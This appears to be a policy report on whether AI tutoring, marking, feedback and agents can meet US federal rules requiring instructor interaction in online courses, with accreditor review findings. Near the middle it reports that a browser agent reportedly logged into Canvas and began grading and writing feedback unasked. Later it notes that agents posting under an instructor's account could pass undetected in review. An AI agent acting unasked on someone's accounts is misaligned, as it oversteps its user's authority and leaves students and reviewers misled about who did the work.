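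Accreditors can also examine AI teaching without deciding who the instructor is. When DEAC asked Maestro University for evidence about its adaptive tutoring, it treated the university's claim as a question of truthful advertising. A university could meet that standard by deleting the claim from its website.

### State laws on AI as the instructor

Some states have passed laws on whether AI can be the instructor. California's Assembly Bill 2370, enacted in 2024, requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications for faculty. Illinois's House Bill 1859, enacted in 2025, requires a qualified individual to teach each community college course and forbids colleges to use AI as the sole source of instruction in that person's place. It still allows faculty to use AI to augment their teaching.

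These laws apply to courses on campus as well as online, while the federal requirement applies only when students are at a distance. But these laws cover only public community colleges, so neither applies to a private online college such as Maestro University, based in Utah.

The state laws also require less than the federal rule. A course in which AI did nearly all the teaching and a qualified instructor appeared once would probably comply with the Illinois ban, because AI would not be the *sole* source of instruction. It would fail the federal test unless the instructor also offered scheduled contact in proportion to the course and responded to students in difficulty. The California law specifies who can be the instructor but not how much that person must interact with students. A college that complies with either state law still has to do most of what the federal aid rules require.

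### What the Department has said since 2025

Since 2025, the U.S. Department of Education has encouraged the use of AI in education, mainly through its grants. In a letter to grantees, announced alongside a proposed funding priority for AI, it affirmed that they may spend federal grant money on AI if the use meets the applicable statutory and regulatory requirements. The interaction requirement therefore still applies to online colleges. The State of North Dakota's *Using Federal Funds to Support AI in Education*, a summary of the 2025 guidance, describes the principle as "support—not replace—educators", which is close to WCET's reading of the 2020 preamble.

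The funding priority became final in April 2026. The U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026) belongs to part 75 of the Department's regulations, which governs grants it awards directly, while the definition of distance education is in part 600. The Secretary can attach the priority to existing grant competitions to give projects involving AI a better chance of funding, but Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, stresses that it is neither a regulation nor a mandate. A college might therefore win a federal grant to build an AI tutor and still be unable to count the tutor's conversations toward the interaction requirement.

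In December 2026 the administration withdrew more than 100 of the Department's guidance documents. *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that one of them dealt with AI bias. A college that relies on a Department letter for some detail of the requirement should check that the letter is still in effect. The exclusion of AI does not depend on such guidance, because it comes from the wording of the rule and the statute.

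### Whether the rule should require a person

Several commenters in 2020 defended the human requirement on behalf of students. One warned of courses that would leave students entirely reliant on "software, apps, games, and prerecorded video". Another cited research in which Latino students did worse online than in face-to-face courses, and interviews in which such students gave the lack of a meaningful relationship with an instructor as one reason. The U.S. Department of Education agreed that interaction with instructors matters, particularly for students who arrive underprepared. This evidence supports some contact over none, but it predates conversational AI. Trials would be needed to determine whether contact with a capable tutoring program would fail the same students.

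Another argument for requiring a human instructor is that it helps prevent fraud, however well AI teaches. Aid money attracts fraud, and software can now do the student's part of many online courses. If software could also be the instructor, aid could pay for a course in which nobody taught or learned, with complete and plausible records on both sides. A qualified person who has to deal with the students makes this harder, though a busy instructor can also be fooled.

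Faculty have their own reasons to favor the requirement. The Department said in the preamble that opposition to online education came largely from concern about educators' jobs, and it called that concern misplaced. The concern is less obviously misplaced now. Legislators who hear from faculty are therefore hearing from people with a stake in the requirement, though that does not make faculty's arguments about students wrong.

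The case for relaxing the requirement starts with the number of students AI could teach. Masterschool's *What is Maestro* presents Maestro as an "AI-native university", free for anyone, in which every student would have a personal AI tutor and learn through conversation, projects and instant feedback instead of lectures and tests. No college could afford to give each student a human tutor for free. The commenter who wanted to abolish the federal definition argued that technology permits detailed monitoring of what online students do, and that many campus courses could not meet the definition either.

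The Department answered that holding class sessions and monitoring students' performance are ordinary teaching. That is true, but a professor who lectures to 500 people in a hall need not show regular and substantive interaction with any of them for the course to receive full aid. An online student might spend forty hours discussing accounting with a patient and accurate AI tutor, and none of that time would count toward the requirement. If the requirement is meant to ensure that students get help, it now excludes some of that help, which comes from the kind of tool the Department praised in 2020.

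The defenders can accept all of this and still support the rule, because it lets a college offer the forty hours as long as a person is also involved. So the dispute is largely about whether the instructor's time helps students enough, or protects enough public money, to justify the higher price of the course. Neither side had much evidence on that in 2020.

One commenter suggested that Congress authorize a demonstration program for competency-based education, in which colleges would try different models of interaction with students under relaxed rules. Congress took roughly this approach to online programs in 1998. The U.S. Department of Education replied that it could not set up such a program on its own because the necessary waivers would exceed its existing authority to run experiments.

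## Sorting the uses of AI in an online course

An instructor can use AI but cannot be replaced by it. A college therefore has to work out which messages, answers and lessons in an online course still involve a qualified person. No faculty member is involved when a chatbot replies to a student. If software drafts a comment on an essay and a professor rewrites it, the professor has taken part, though perhaps only briefly. Many of the uses that colleges now have to judge fall between these two cases.

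### Four questions to ask of each contact

A reviewer can sort these contacts with four questions, each of which comes from a different part of the federal rules:

1. Who started it? In a correspondence course, the student initiates most of the interaction.
2. Who supplied the academic judgment? Only interaction with an instructor counts, and an instructor is an individual.
3. Was it scheduled, or did monitoring prompt it? The college owes students both scheduled opportunities and outreach when they struggle.
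4. Which of the five listed activities would it be? These are direct instruction, assessment or feedback, answering questions about the content, leading a discussion, and anything else the accreditor has approved.

The question about judgment matters most. The rule requires interaction between students and an instructor and does not use the phrase "academic judgment." But software can now write almost anything an instructor could write, so the name at the bottom of a message no longer shows whether an instructor took part. An instructor who takes part decides something about the content, such as whether an argument is sound or what a student has misunderstood. If software made that decision alone, the student has interacted with software, and the answers to the other three questions don't matter.

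If an instructor supplied the judgment, the other questions show which duty the contact helps to meet. For example, a reply to a student's question is substantive but does not help meet the requirement for scheduled interaction.

| Use of AI | Who starts it | Whose judgment | Timing | Closest activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor that answers questions | Student | Software | On demand | Answering questions | No |
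| Automatic marking | Student, by submitting work | Software or an answer key | Follows the deadlines | Assessment | No |
| AI-drafted feedback that the instructor edits | Instructor | Instructor | Scheduled, if the return date is | Feedback | Yes |
| AI-drafted feedback that the instructor approves unread | Instructor, in name | Software | Scheduled, if the return date is | Feedback | Almost certainly not |
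| Agent's messages in the instructor's name | Software | Software | Usually prompted by monitoring | Often none | No, but unsettled if the instructor wrote the text |
| Lecture by a synthetic likeness | College | Software or a script | Any time | Direct instruction | No |
| AI moderation of a discussion | Software | Software | Scheduled | Leading a discussion | No, but unsettled if the instructor shares the work |
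| Alerts about struggling students | Software, then instructor | Instructor | Prompted by monitoring | Feedback or answering questions | The instructor's contact does |

### Tutoring, marking and feedback

An AI tutor does not meet the requirement for judgment, and the preamble covers it almost by name. A college can still offer one without losing anything under the aid rules, but it can't count the tutor's answers as regular and substantive interaction. Axios' *AI tutors coming to California Community Colleges* (2025) reported in October 2025 on the arrival of a tutor from Nectir, which focuses on community colleges because their students often can't afford private tutoring.

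The tutor can still cause trouble indirectly, because students who would have written to the instructor may ask the tutor instead. The rule makes an instructor responsible for responding when a student asks for help. If a student types "can I talk to the professor about this?" into the chat window, the college has arguably received such a request and needs a way to pass it on to the instructor. United States University's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires any AI system that interacts with students to offer a clear route to qualified human help, and to identify itself as automated where a reasonable person might take it for a human.

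An instructor can use the tutor's transcripts to plan interaction that does count. Suppose she reads them on Monday, finds that a third of the class has confused correlation with causation, and spends twenty minutes of Tuesday's live session on it. That session counts because it is direct instruction.

Automatic marking is a slightly harder case because an instructor may have written the answer key and even the explanation shown beside each wrong answer. But she made those judgments before the student did any work, and every student who chooses the same answer gets the same response. A textbook with answers in the back contains its author's judgment in the same way, and nobody would call reading it an interaction with the author. If the instructor looks at the marks and writes to a student about a recurring mistake, that message is her own feedback and counts.

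AI-drafted feedback that the instructor edits should count as substantive interaction. The rule lists "assessing or providing feedback on a student's coursework" as a qualifying activity and does not specify how an instructor must compose the feedback. Teachers have long used rubrics and banks of stock comments. This is an inference from the text, since the Department has not ruled on AI drafts, but the Department's hope, expressed in the preamble, that AI would make interaction between faculty and students more effective also supports this reading.

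An instructor who uses AI to draft feedback must still read the student's work to assess it, and the amount of editing is a poor guide to whether they did. An instructor who reads the essay and the draft comment, agrees with the comment and changes nothing has assessed the essay, while one who softens two adjectives without opening the essay has only proofread the software's assessment. United States University lets AI help draft feedback but requires faculty to review the underlying work and make the final evaluative judgment.

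A college that wanted to count AI feedback an instructor approved without reading would have to argue that the instructor "provided" it by pressing the button. The word can be read that way, but the listed activities are examples of "engaging students in teaching, learning, and assessment", and it is hard to see how an instructor could engage a student in assessment without knowing what the student wrote. No text addresses this directly. A college would still be unwise to rely on the gap, because the same argument would let an instructor approve feedback on a thousand essays with one click.

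Many instructors will read only some of the drafts carefully, perhaps those for borderline essays. It is sensible to count only the feedback on the essays that the instructor read. Every student still needs an opportunity for substantive interaction, so an instructor who reads only the borderline essays must offer the stronger students something else.

### Messages, lectures and discussions

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using other software. In an online course, an agent might detect that a student has missed two quizzes, write to her in the instructor's name, read her answer and reply. To the student, this looks like the outreach that the rule requires.

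*AI in Teaching and Learning* (Todd, Parker-Parnell and Ranck, 2026), a memorandum sent to California's community college leaders on 3 August 2026, warned that interaction generated by such agents "may not satisfy" the state and federal requirements. Colleges that substitute it for the instructor's own interaction may put their compliance and their students' aid at risk. The system's vice chancellor of academic affairs issued the memorandum jointly with the presidents of its academic senate and its association of chief instructional officers, so faculty representatives and administrators agreed on the warning.

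"May not" is more tentative than the federal preamble, which rules out interaction that doesn't involve an instructor. The caution makes some sense because "agent" covers very different uses. One agent might send an instructor's words at the time she chose, while another holds a conversation she never sees. The conversation does not count toward the requirement, because no individual exercised any judgment in it.

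An instructor does not meet this part of the rule by taking responsibility for an AI agent's exchanges with a student. The instructor must be responsible for "promptly and proactively engaging in substantive interaction with the student", and substantive interaction is by definition with an instructor. A college might argue that "responsible for" lets the instructor delegate the writing to an agent, as a manager can be responsible for letters that an assistant sends, but the student would still be interacting with a machine rather than an instructor.

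The unsettled case is a message that the instructor writes and software sends. For example, an instructor might write an explanation of sampling error and set the system to send it to anyone who scores below 60 percent on the third quiz. She decided what to explain, and the software only applied the threshold she chose. A reviewer who stressed authorship might accept the message as feedback, while one who stressed the word "interaction" might see it as course material delivered by email. If the message invites a reply and the instructor answers the replies herself, her answers count even if the original message does not. A message that only tells the student to catch up does not count, because it contains nothing about the course content.

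An AI agent may also contact students without anyone having decided that it should. *AI Agents*, a University of Missouri System guidance page for teachers, describes a second-hand report that the Comet browser, which can act on its user's behalf, logged into the Canvas course system and began grading and writing feedback without being asked. If the report is right, an instructor could have feedback on record that she neither wrote nor knew about. Missouri tells its teachers not to open Canvas with an unapproved agent. United States University requires explicit approval for each kind of action an agent may take, including sending messages.

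A lecture by a synthetic likeness of the instructor does not count as direct instruction because, as with a recorded lecture, the instructor isn't teaching live. This is true even if the likeness looks and sounds like her and can answer questions as they arise. The lecture would count if she spoke live and only her image on the screen were artificial.

The regulation lists ways for an instructor to interact with students, and the recorded likeness only presents material to them. This makes it hard to count the likeness as "providing information" about the content, another activity on the list, even though the Department has not restricted that activity to live contact. If one-way material were enough, any course with readings would already have one of its two required activities. The likeness can still be good material, and cheaper to update than a film of the instructor.

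AI moderation of discussions is the use least certain to meet the requirement. If software sets the question, prompts quiet students, answers confused ones and sums up, no instructor has led the discussion. But an instructor may use the software as an aid, for example to summarize eighty posts before she writes her own response, and her response counts. The hard cases lie in between, as when the instructor writes the opening question, the software handles a week of replies, and she adds a closing paragraph. The Department decides case by case whether that is enough. A college that relies on discussions for one of its two activities should also have the instructor reply to students during the week.

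### Alerts that lead to an instructor

Of the eight uses, software that flags struggling students fits the rule best, because a college may use software for the monitoring the rule requires. The instructor can use the alert to see whom to contact, but the alert itself does not count as interaction.

Her message then has to be about the coursework. Many colleges have an early-warning system that prompts an email such as "I noticed you haven't been active, is everything all right?" This is kind and may keep a student enrolled, but it is not substantive. A better message would mention the problem set the student failed, explain the step that went wrong and offer a time to talk. AI can help here too, by showing the instructor the student's recent mistakes before she writes.

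Alert software can miss students who need help. An alert based on missed deadlines will not catch a student who submits everything on time but understands little of it, and the rule requires monitoring of success as well as engagement. United States University classifies alerts that use student data as at least high-impact AI, so its AI governance committee must fully review them and a person must have final authority over any decision. The interaction requirement does not demand this much, but the process gives someone a reason to check which students the system overlooks.

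### One course under five plans

Most courses will mix several of these uses, and aid depends on whether the course as a whole meets the definition. The following example and its figures are invented.

A college offers a three-credit introductory statistics course over 15 weeks to 35 students. Each student asks two questions a week, submits 12 problem sets and writes three reports, due in weeks 4, 8 and 12. Software flags an average of four students a week. Over the term that makes 1,050 questions, 420 problem sets, 105 reports and 60 alerts. Students also send the instructor 20 emails about the content over the term. The plans for the course differ in what the instructor does, but in all of them an AI tutor answers the questions, software marks the problem sets and AI drafts the feedback on the reports.

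The instructor needs 10 minutes to answer an email, 12 to read a report and edit the draft comments, 10 to write to a flagged student, and 15 each week to look through the alerts. Approving a comment without reading it takes her 10 seconds. She holds seven one-hour live sessions, in the even-numbered weeks.

| Plan | What the instructor does | Hours in the term | Time per week | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
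| Software-led | Answers emails, approves feedback unread; an agent writes to flagged students | 3.6 | 15 minutes | Fails |
| Shared | Answers emails, edits feedback, holds live sessions, checks alerts, writes to flagged students | 45 | 3 hours | Passes |
| Shared, by appointment | As in the shared plan, but holds a live session only if a student books one | 38 | 2½ hours | Unsettled |
| Lean | Answers emails, approves feedback unread, holds live sessions, checks alerts, writes to flagged students | 24 | 1 hour 40 minutes | Probably passes |
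| Lean, with an agent | As in the lean plan, but an agent writes to flagged students | 14 | 1 hour | Fails |

A dashboard would show a lot of activity under the software-led plan. The tutor, the marker, the feedback tool and the agent produce 1,635 contacts, which with the instructor's 20 emails comes to about 47 for each student. Only the emails count toward the requirement, and students started all of them. The instructor performs only one of the listed activities, offers nothing on a schedule and never approaches a struggling student, so the course is a correspondence course.

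Under the shared plan, the AI still handles 1,470 contacts, and the course comfortably meets the requirement. The instructor teaches live, gives feedback and answers questions, and the rule requires only two of these activities. Students know the dates of the live sessions in advance. She writes to the students the alerts flag, and the last report is due early enough for students to get her comments before the course ends.

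If she replaces the fixed sessions with appointments, she saves at most 28 minutes a week and makes it uncertain whether the course meets the requirement. The interaction is still substantive, because she gives feedback and answers questions. But the only scheduled contact left is the feedback on the three reports, assuming the syllabus gives dates for returning it. Three occasions in 15 weeks may not be in proportion to a three-credit course, so the fixed sessions are worth the time as a precaution.

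Of the plans with a good chance of meeting the requirement, the lean plan gives students the least interaction with the instructor. She teaches and answers questions in each live session, which counts as two activities, and nothing on the list requires her to mark anything. A strict reviewer could object that substantive interaction must engage students in "teaching, learning, *and* assessment", and that software does all the assessing here. But the rule lets a college choose any two activities, and some pairs, such as answering questions and leading discussions, include no assessment. The college has the stronger argument, but it would be safer if the instructor read at least one of the three reports.

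The course then meets the requirement only because the instructor spends forty minutes a week writing to flagged students. If an agent wrote those messages instead, no instructor would be responding to the monitoring and the course would no longer meet it, even though students would receive the same number of messages, possibly faster and better written.

Growing enrollment makes this change tempting. If the lean course grew to 350 students, the live sessions would still take seven hours, but the alerts would rise to 600 and the time spent on messages to 100 hours, or nearly seven hours a week. Outreach grows more than any other part of the instructor's work in the lean plan, so an administrator looking for savings would start there. If the college compressed the course into eight weeks and kept the sessions fortnightly, it would offer four sessions instead of seven for the same content,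 which would raise the question of proportion again.

### What colleges have put in their policies

United States University, which teaches at a distance, answers the question about judgment most directly. It allows AI to supplement the interaction that federal rules require but not to replace it. Faculty must stay "identifiable, available, responsible for the course", and "automated activity alone does not establish instructor interaction." Aspen University's *Faculty Handbook* has the same provisions on feedback and interaction, word for word. These provisions settle the cases of the tutor, the agent and the unread feedback about as firmly as a college can by itself, but they don't specify how much of a discussion the instructor must lead.

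Other colleges regulate the instructor's part without mentioning AI. Georgia College's *Distance Education Policy* (2026), a motion its academic policy committee submitted in March 2026, requires interaction to be with an instructor as the accreditor defines one, which excludes AI. It also requires the instructor to initiate the interaction, which the federal definition does not. Read literally, the motion would not count an instructor's answers to students' questions, although it lists answering questions as a substantive activity. California's state regulation, as Todd and colleagues describe it, also asks for instructor-initiated contact. Such a policy protects a college's courses from becoming correspondence study, but it also gives a reviewer grounds to fault a course that meets the federal rule.

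The University of Kentucky's *Regular and Substantive Interaction Policy* (2026), which takes effect in spring 2027, goes further and covers all courses at every level, both online and on campus, including large lectures. The instructor of record must interact with students in at least two of the usual ways and complete training on the requirement. Requiring this interaction from the instructor of record is stricter than the federal rule, which counts the combined contact of several qualified instructors.

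Some guidance is looser than the rule. Anne Arundel Community College's *Online Instruction Guidelines* begin with AI and automation and rightly note that aid eligibility depends on regular interaction with students. But they refer to interaction by "faculty and instructional staff members", and contact with staff who lack the accreditor's qualifications does not count, just as contact with a chatbot does not. A college that keeps AI out of the instructor's role may still overlook an unqualified person in that role.

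The California memorandum is broader and less binding than any of these policies. Todd and colleagues asked each college and district to develop its own framework for AI in teaching, rather than setting a rule for every classroom. The chancellor's office will help share effective frameworks in spring 2027. They also recommended that colleges tell students when AI supports feedback or assessment, consider consent and ways to opt out, and give students a way to ask for a review. A student who opts out of AI-drafted feedback would need an instructor to write it from scratch, so a college that offers this choice has to allow for the instructor's time.

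They argue that where AI affects workload, class size or the evaluation of faculty, the college should negotiate with the union instead of treating the matter as academic policy. This applies directly to the worked example, because whether an instructor has three hours a week for 35 students or for 350 is a question of workload and class size. The answer may affect the course's compliance more than any sentence about AI in the policy.

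### Colleges built around AI teaching

The catalogs of the two Maestro institutions show how colleges that sell AI teaching describe their human instructors. These catalogs are more conventional than the advertising of Masterschool, which owns the university in Utah and has a stake in the college in Dallas.

Maestro College, a Dallas school called Peloton College until June 2025, published its *2026-2027 Catalog* in January 2026. The college took federal grants and loans at the time, so the interaction requirement applied to it. It was also on probation with its accreditor over its 2024 financial statements, according to its *Student Information* page. Months later, the accreditor moved to revoke its accreditation.

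The catalog describes the college's programs as "taught by experienced professionals and educators" who give individual attention to every student. It limits campus and hybrid programs to 30 students per instructor in lectures and 20 in labs. These limits do not apply to the two associate degrees offered entirely online, in business administration and AI software engineering, in which the college assigns work weekly and students do it on their own schedule.

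The AI software engineering degree lasts 90 weeks and lists 1,250 "contact hours", of which 890 are lectures. The program has no class times, so it is unclear whom a student has contact with during a lecture hour. The program's description also lists "synchronous online delivery of classes" under the heading "Asynchronous Distance Education." This may be an error left over from another program's entry, but live classes with an instructor would be direct instruction on a schedule and would do much to meet the federal requirement.

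To stay enrolled in a ten-week term, a student in these Maestro College programs must complete some academic activity in weeks 1, 4, 5 and 10. An interactive computer tutorial, an assignment, an exam or a conversation with an instructor all qualify. This is a reasonable test of academic engagement, but a student could pass it all four times without any contact with an instructor. The college's records of each academic event must include an instructor's name, but the name doesn't establish who judged the student's work. The college may well have arranged more instructor contact than these passages describe, but its students would need to see a schedule of that contact to know.

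The Utah school does not take part in the federal aid programs, so the requirement does not currently apply to it. Maestro University's *2026-2027 Catalog* (2026) repeats that faculty serve as mentors, coaches and subject experts, and says a student must have an assigned instructor to be considered active. It also provides for final exams and projects, which is hard to reconcile with the owner's promise of learning without tests. Faculty may hold a video conference in which a student defends an exam or project in real time. The university presents this as a check on cheating, but it would also be strong evidence of interaction, since a qualified person questions one student about the content and judges the answers. The evidence would be stronger if every course required the conference, which is now left to faculty to decide.

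The London School of Innovation (LSI), in Britain, makes a similar division of labor more explicit. Times Higher Education's *Degree-awarding powers for new provider with AI-taught courses* reports that LSI assigns students AI "private tutors". An avatar can present the material, and each module ends with a "Socratic dialogue" between the student and the AI tutor. In *The case for AI native university*, LSI says that academic staff decide what to teach and how to assess it, and that the AI tutor works within limits they set. It argues that students get more individual contact with academics than on a comparable part-time master's course, because AI takes over the repeated delivery of material.

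US aid rules do not govern LSI's courses, but the four questions can still be applied to them. The avatar and the Socratic dialogue would not count. The academics' decisions about the curriculum would not count either, because they make them before any student arrives. The school's sample week also includes a one-to-one meeting on Friday, where the student and a personal academic tutor discuss a dissertation idea. Such meetings would count if the school scheduled them throughout the course and the tutor met the accreditor's qualifications.

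## Reviewing courses and keeping evidence

A college can design a course that meets the interaction requirement and still not know whether the instructor teaches it that way. For example, the instructor may schedule seven live sessions and drop the last four without telling the college. The U.S. Department of Education expects colleges to have written policies and make periodic checks, but not to log every exchange.

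This spares instructors a good deal of paperwork, since a full log for the statistics course described earlier would need an entry for every email, comment, live session and message to a struggling student. But between checks, only the students can see whether the interaction takes place, and a check usually covers only some of the courses. The value of a check depends on how reviewers pick those courses and what they accept as proof.

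### Documents and the course record

Reviewers usually start with documents written before the term began. The written policy shows what the college expects of all instructors. The syllabus shows what one instructor promised, such as weekly office hours or a date for returning essays, and it is the best evidence that students knew about the contact in advance. California's community colleges also use a distance education addendum, a form on which faculty explain how a course will work online.

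The reviewer then opens the course's learning platform and looks for evidence of interaction in announcements, comments on graded work, the instructor's discussion posts, and any notes of office hours. The reviewer checks whether announcements explain something about the subject or only repeat deadlines, and whether the instructor's contact with students continues through the term.

A college can have excellent documents and still have courses that don't meet the requirement. Fresno City College in California has an extensive faculty policy on interaction, gives its online instructors five weeks of training, and considers the quality of their interaction when it evaluates them. Every online course has an addendum. But reviewers found that fewer than 85 percent of about 70 randomly chosen asynchronous courses met the requirement, according to the Accrediting Commission for Community and Junior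 Colleges (ACCJC, 2025), which accredits California's community colleges.

### How ACCJC samples online courses

The 85 percent mark comes from ACCJC's own procedure. About 66 percent of students at its member colleges take distance courses, according to ACCJC's *2024-25 Strategic Initiative*, and the commission has had to make more recommendations about interaction than before. An older appendix to its reviewer guide, *Protocol for Reviewing Distance Education*, acknowledged that review teams could find half of a college's courses compliant and still reach different outcomes. It also warned that a team visiting early in the term might arrive before there was any regular interaction to see.

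ACCJC reviewers now look at finished courses from the previous term, and at least 85 percent of the courses in the sample must show regular and substantive interaction. Under the 2024 version of ACCJC's *Protocol for Distance Education Review*, the college itself drew a random sample of 5 percent of its online sections, with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 50. Under the current version, the college gives the review team a complete list of its fully online credit courses, and the team's chair draws the sample.

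The sample is also larger, ranging from 29 courses at the smallest colleges to 66 at the largest. If 85 percent or more pass, the review of online courses ends there. Otherwise the team raises the matter with the college and draws a second random sample, of 33 to 92 courses, for its site visit. If that sample also falls short, the team recommends that the commission find the college out of compliance. At a college with 250 online courses, reviewers would have looked at 15 under the 2024 procedure. They now look at 56, and 48 must pass. If fewer do, 63 of 73 must pass in the second sample.

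The sample sizes match the standard formula for estimating a percentage to within ten points, with 90 percent confidence in the first round and 95 percent in the second. A college with nearly 2,000 online courses, of which 80 percent really comply, still has about a one in eight chance of passing on the first sample of 66, which ends the review. A college where 90 percent comply has about the same chance of falling short in the first round, but it gets a second sample, and its chance of failing both is below one in a hundred. The procedure therefore protects good colleges from bad luck much better than it catches mediocre ones, which suits an accreditor that treats the first round as advice.

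The 85 percent mark is also more lenient than federal law, which applies the definition to each course separately. Our college with 250 online courses could pass even if 37 of them were really correspondence courses. The college would keep its eligibility, because the limit on correspondence courses is half of all courses, but students in those 37 might have received more aid than the law allows, and an accreditor's approval doesn't settle whether they did.

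Reviewers also have little time for each course. The protocol assigns one or two team members to the work. If two people split 66 courses and spend 20 minutes on each, they each need 11 hours, on top of their ordinary jobs at other colleges. In 20 minutes a reviewer can read the syllabus, skim the announcements and open a few graded assignments.

### What the reviews found

The worst published result is from Yuba College. ACCJC's *Peer Review Team Report* (2026) found that 15 of the 30 asynchronous courses reviewed there met the standard. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, which is still far below 85 percent. In the better courses, instructors gave frequent, personalized feedback and posted more than reminders. In others, the reviewers saw "little to no interaction", and the assignments, announcements and materials were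 all automated. Nothing in the findings suggests that this took advanced AI, and ordinary quiz software and prewritten announcements are enough to run a course without a teacher.

Reedley College failed partly for lack of visible evidence, because some of its instructors communicated with students on platforms outside the college's own system. ACCJC's *Peer Review Team Report* (2025) on the college says that such interaction must be "directly observable and easily accessible". An instructor who answers thirty questions a week in a messaging app may be teaching very well, but a reviewer who cannot open the app has to mark the course as if she had not answered them.

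ACCJC (2025) gave Reedley College three years to comply and asked for a follow-up report by 1 October 2026. The college's *Follow-Up Report* (2026) lists 52 training sessions in one academic year and new evaluation forms for online teaching. The college also reviewed its own courses, starting in fall 2025 with instructors who volunteered. In spring 2026 it took a random sample of 75 courses, which is better evidence because instructors who volunteer probably expect to do well. The report does not include how many of the 75 courses passed, which would show whether the training worked.

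Reedley also checked all of its online syllabi and gave faculty an AI bot that reviews a syllabus and suggests corrections. This should help students by giving them clearer information on office hours and feedback. It also makes a syllabus weaker evidence of the instructor's intentions, because software can fill in missing sentences about interaction.

Other colleges did better. ACCJC (2026) found that Coastline College, which teaches about 85 percent of its courses at a distance, met the standard. Coastline lets each department define its own interaction practices, and the reviewers encouraged it to keep them consistent. College of the Sequoias also met the standard, after a first round that raised questions about its online courses. ACCJC (2026) credited the college with an "all-hands-on-deck approach" to answering those questions. The two-stage procedure is supposed to work this way, with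 colleges fixing problems raised in the first round before the second one counts.

Some colleges passed but still received recommendations. ACCJC (2026) recommended that Orange Coast College make sure interaction was "occurring and being documented" in all its distance courses. ACCJC (2026) also recommended that Woodland Community College bring its interaction practices into line with the commission's rubric.

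Colleges' own reviews tend to be slower and gentler. Napa Valley College schedules a peer review of each online teacher's courses every six years and notifies the teacher a semester ahead. The teacher assesses the course first, and the reviewers train together so that they apply the rubric consistently. This process seems well designed for improving a course, but it is a weak check because an instructor with a semester's notice can tidy up one course, and the next review is six years away.

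### What counts as interaction in a review

ACCJC's reviewers use a spreadsheet, the *DE Assessment Tool for Peer Reviewers*, to mark an X for each kind of interaction they see in a course section. The spreadsheet then calculates whether the section has enough kinds. This makes reviewers more consistent, but the result depends heavily on what qualifies for an X.

ACCJC's *Distance Education Review*, a list of answers to common questions, closely follows the Department on marking. An automatic grade does not count because the student has interacted "with a computer, not an instructor". The review is more generous on lectures. A slide presentation with a recorded voiceover does not count as direct instruction, but ACCJC counts it as providing information about the course content, another of the listed activities. A course could therefore meet one of its two required activities with recordings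 made years earlier.

Reviewers don't have to watch recordings of live classes. They check the syllabus to confirm that the class was live and to see what the instructor covered. Live classes are the strongest form of contact in the rule but get one of the lightest checks, and a reviewer would not notice if the instructor had canceled half the sessions. ACCJC also doesn't prescribe who may give feedback. It relies on the college to follow its own hiring policies, so a reviewer who sees comments from a teaching aide has no separate test of whether the aide qualifies as an instructor.

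These choices are understandable, since a team of volunteers can't watch 60 courses' worth of video and colleges would resent it if they tried. But the procedure dates from a time when reviewers could assume they knew who had written a comment.

### Why platform records have become weaker evidence

A learning platform records which account did what, and when. It might show that the instructor's account posted a 150-word comment on a student's essay at 9:14 p.m. on a Tuesday. Until recently, a reviewer could reasonably infer that the instructor had read the essay and written the comment, because only a person who had read the essay could write a relevant comment on it, and nobody else had much reason to do so from her account.

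A language model can now write an instructor's comment in seconds, and an AI agent signed in as the instructor can post it. The log entry would be the same as if she had posted it herself, so it does not show whether she wrote, edited, read, or even knew about the comment.

The old signs of good teaching don't help much either. Reviewers at Yuba College praised feedback that was frequent, prompt, personalized and detailed. Those were sensible things to look for when automatic feedback gave the same canned sentence to every student who chose the same answer, but a language model's feedback has all four qualities by default. In a review that rewards length and promptness, a software-led course may well look better than one taught by a tired instructor with a hundred essays to read.

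A reviewer needs to know whether the instructor read the student's essay. Programs that claim to detect AI writing wouldn't show this, because an instructor may use AI to draft feedback as long as she makes the judgment herself. These programs also make mistakes.

Timestamps can expose the most obvious cases of instructors approving draft comments unread. In the statistics course, reading 35 reports and editing the draft comments takes seven hours, while approving them unread takes less than six minutes. Thirty-five detailed comments posted within six minutes would be hard to explain, unless the instructor wrote them elsewhere and uploaded them together. But an agent can easily spread its posts over an evening, and more posts would soon be spread out this way if a college began checking timestamps.

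### Records that would show more

Under the interaction requirement, colleges do not have to keep any of the records below, but each would give a reviewer information that the platform's ordinary log leaves out.

| Record | What it adds | What it misses | Cost | Privacy price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft stored beside the final comment | What the instructor changed | An instructor who read the essay and agreed with the draft | The platform has to keep both versions | Exposes how each instructor works |
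| List of approved agents and their permissions | Whether software could read, draft or post in the course | Agents running in an instructor's own browser | Low, if the college controls access centrally | Slight |
| Note of each live session, with topic and attendance | That the session took place | How good it was | A few minutes per session | Slight for a note, high for a recording |
| Student confirmation | Whether students remember dealing with the instructor | Students who don't reply or can't tell who wrote to them | A short survey and someone to read it | Students may fear that the instructor will identify them |
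| Conversation with the instructor about a few comments | Whether the instructor knows the students' work | Anything outside the chosen examples | About 15 minutes per course | Slight for students, but instructors may feel accused |

Stored drafts can't always show whether an instructor reviewed them, because an instructor who agrees with every word of a draft leaves the same record as one who never opened it. If the college counted edits, instructors would learn to make a few pointless ones. The U.S. Department of Education's summary of comments on the 2020 rule includes one that welcomed the rule for reducing the need to assign "largely pointless work" to satisfy the standard. A rule about edits would create similar work for instructors.

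The list of permissions is probably the most useful evidence for the effort it takes to keep. If a college's platform settings allow an agent to draft feedback but not to post it, then a person had to release each comment. That doesn't prove that the person read it, but it rules out the agent conversing with students without the instructor's knowledge. The settings don't restrict an agent that an instructor runs in her own browser, because it uses her login and the platform can't distinguish its actions from hers.

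Live sessions give the strongest evidence that a person is teaching, at least until AI-generated likenesses that answer in real time become common. A college doesn't need to record the sessions to prove they took place. A recording captures students' faces, voices and mistakes, and some students will ask fewer questions if they know a stranger may watch. A log of each session's date, topic and attendance is enough for most reviews, and it would let ACCJC's reviewers check more than the syllabus.

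Students take part in the interaction, so it makes sense to ask them about it, using questions they can answer from their own knowledge. Students asked "Did an AI write your feedback?" may have to guess. Reviewers can instead ask "Has your instructor spoken or written to you about a mistake in your own work, and roughly when?" and compare the answers with the course record. Surveys at the end of a course miss the students who dropped out, who are often the ones the instructor should have contacted.

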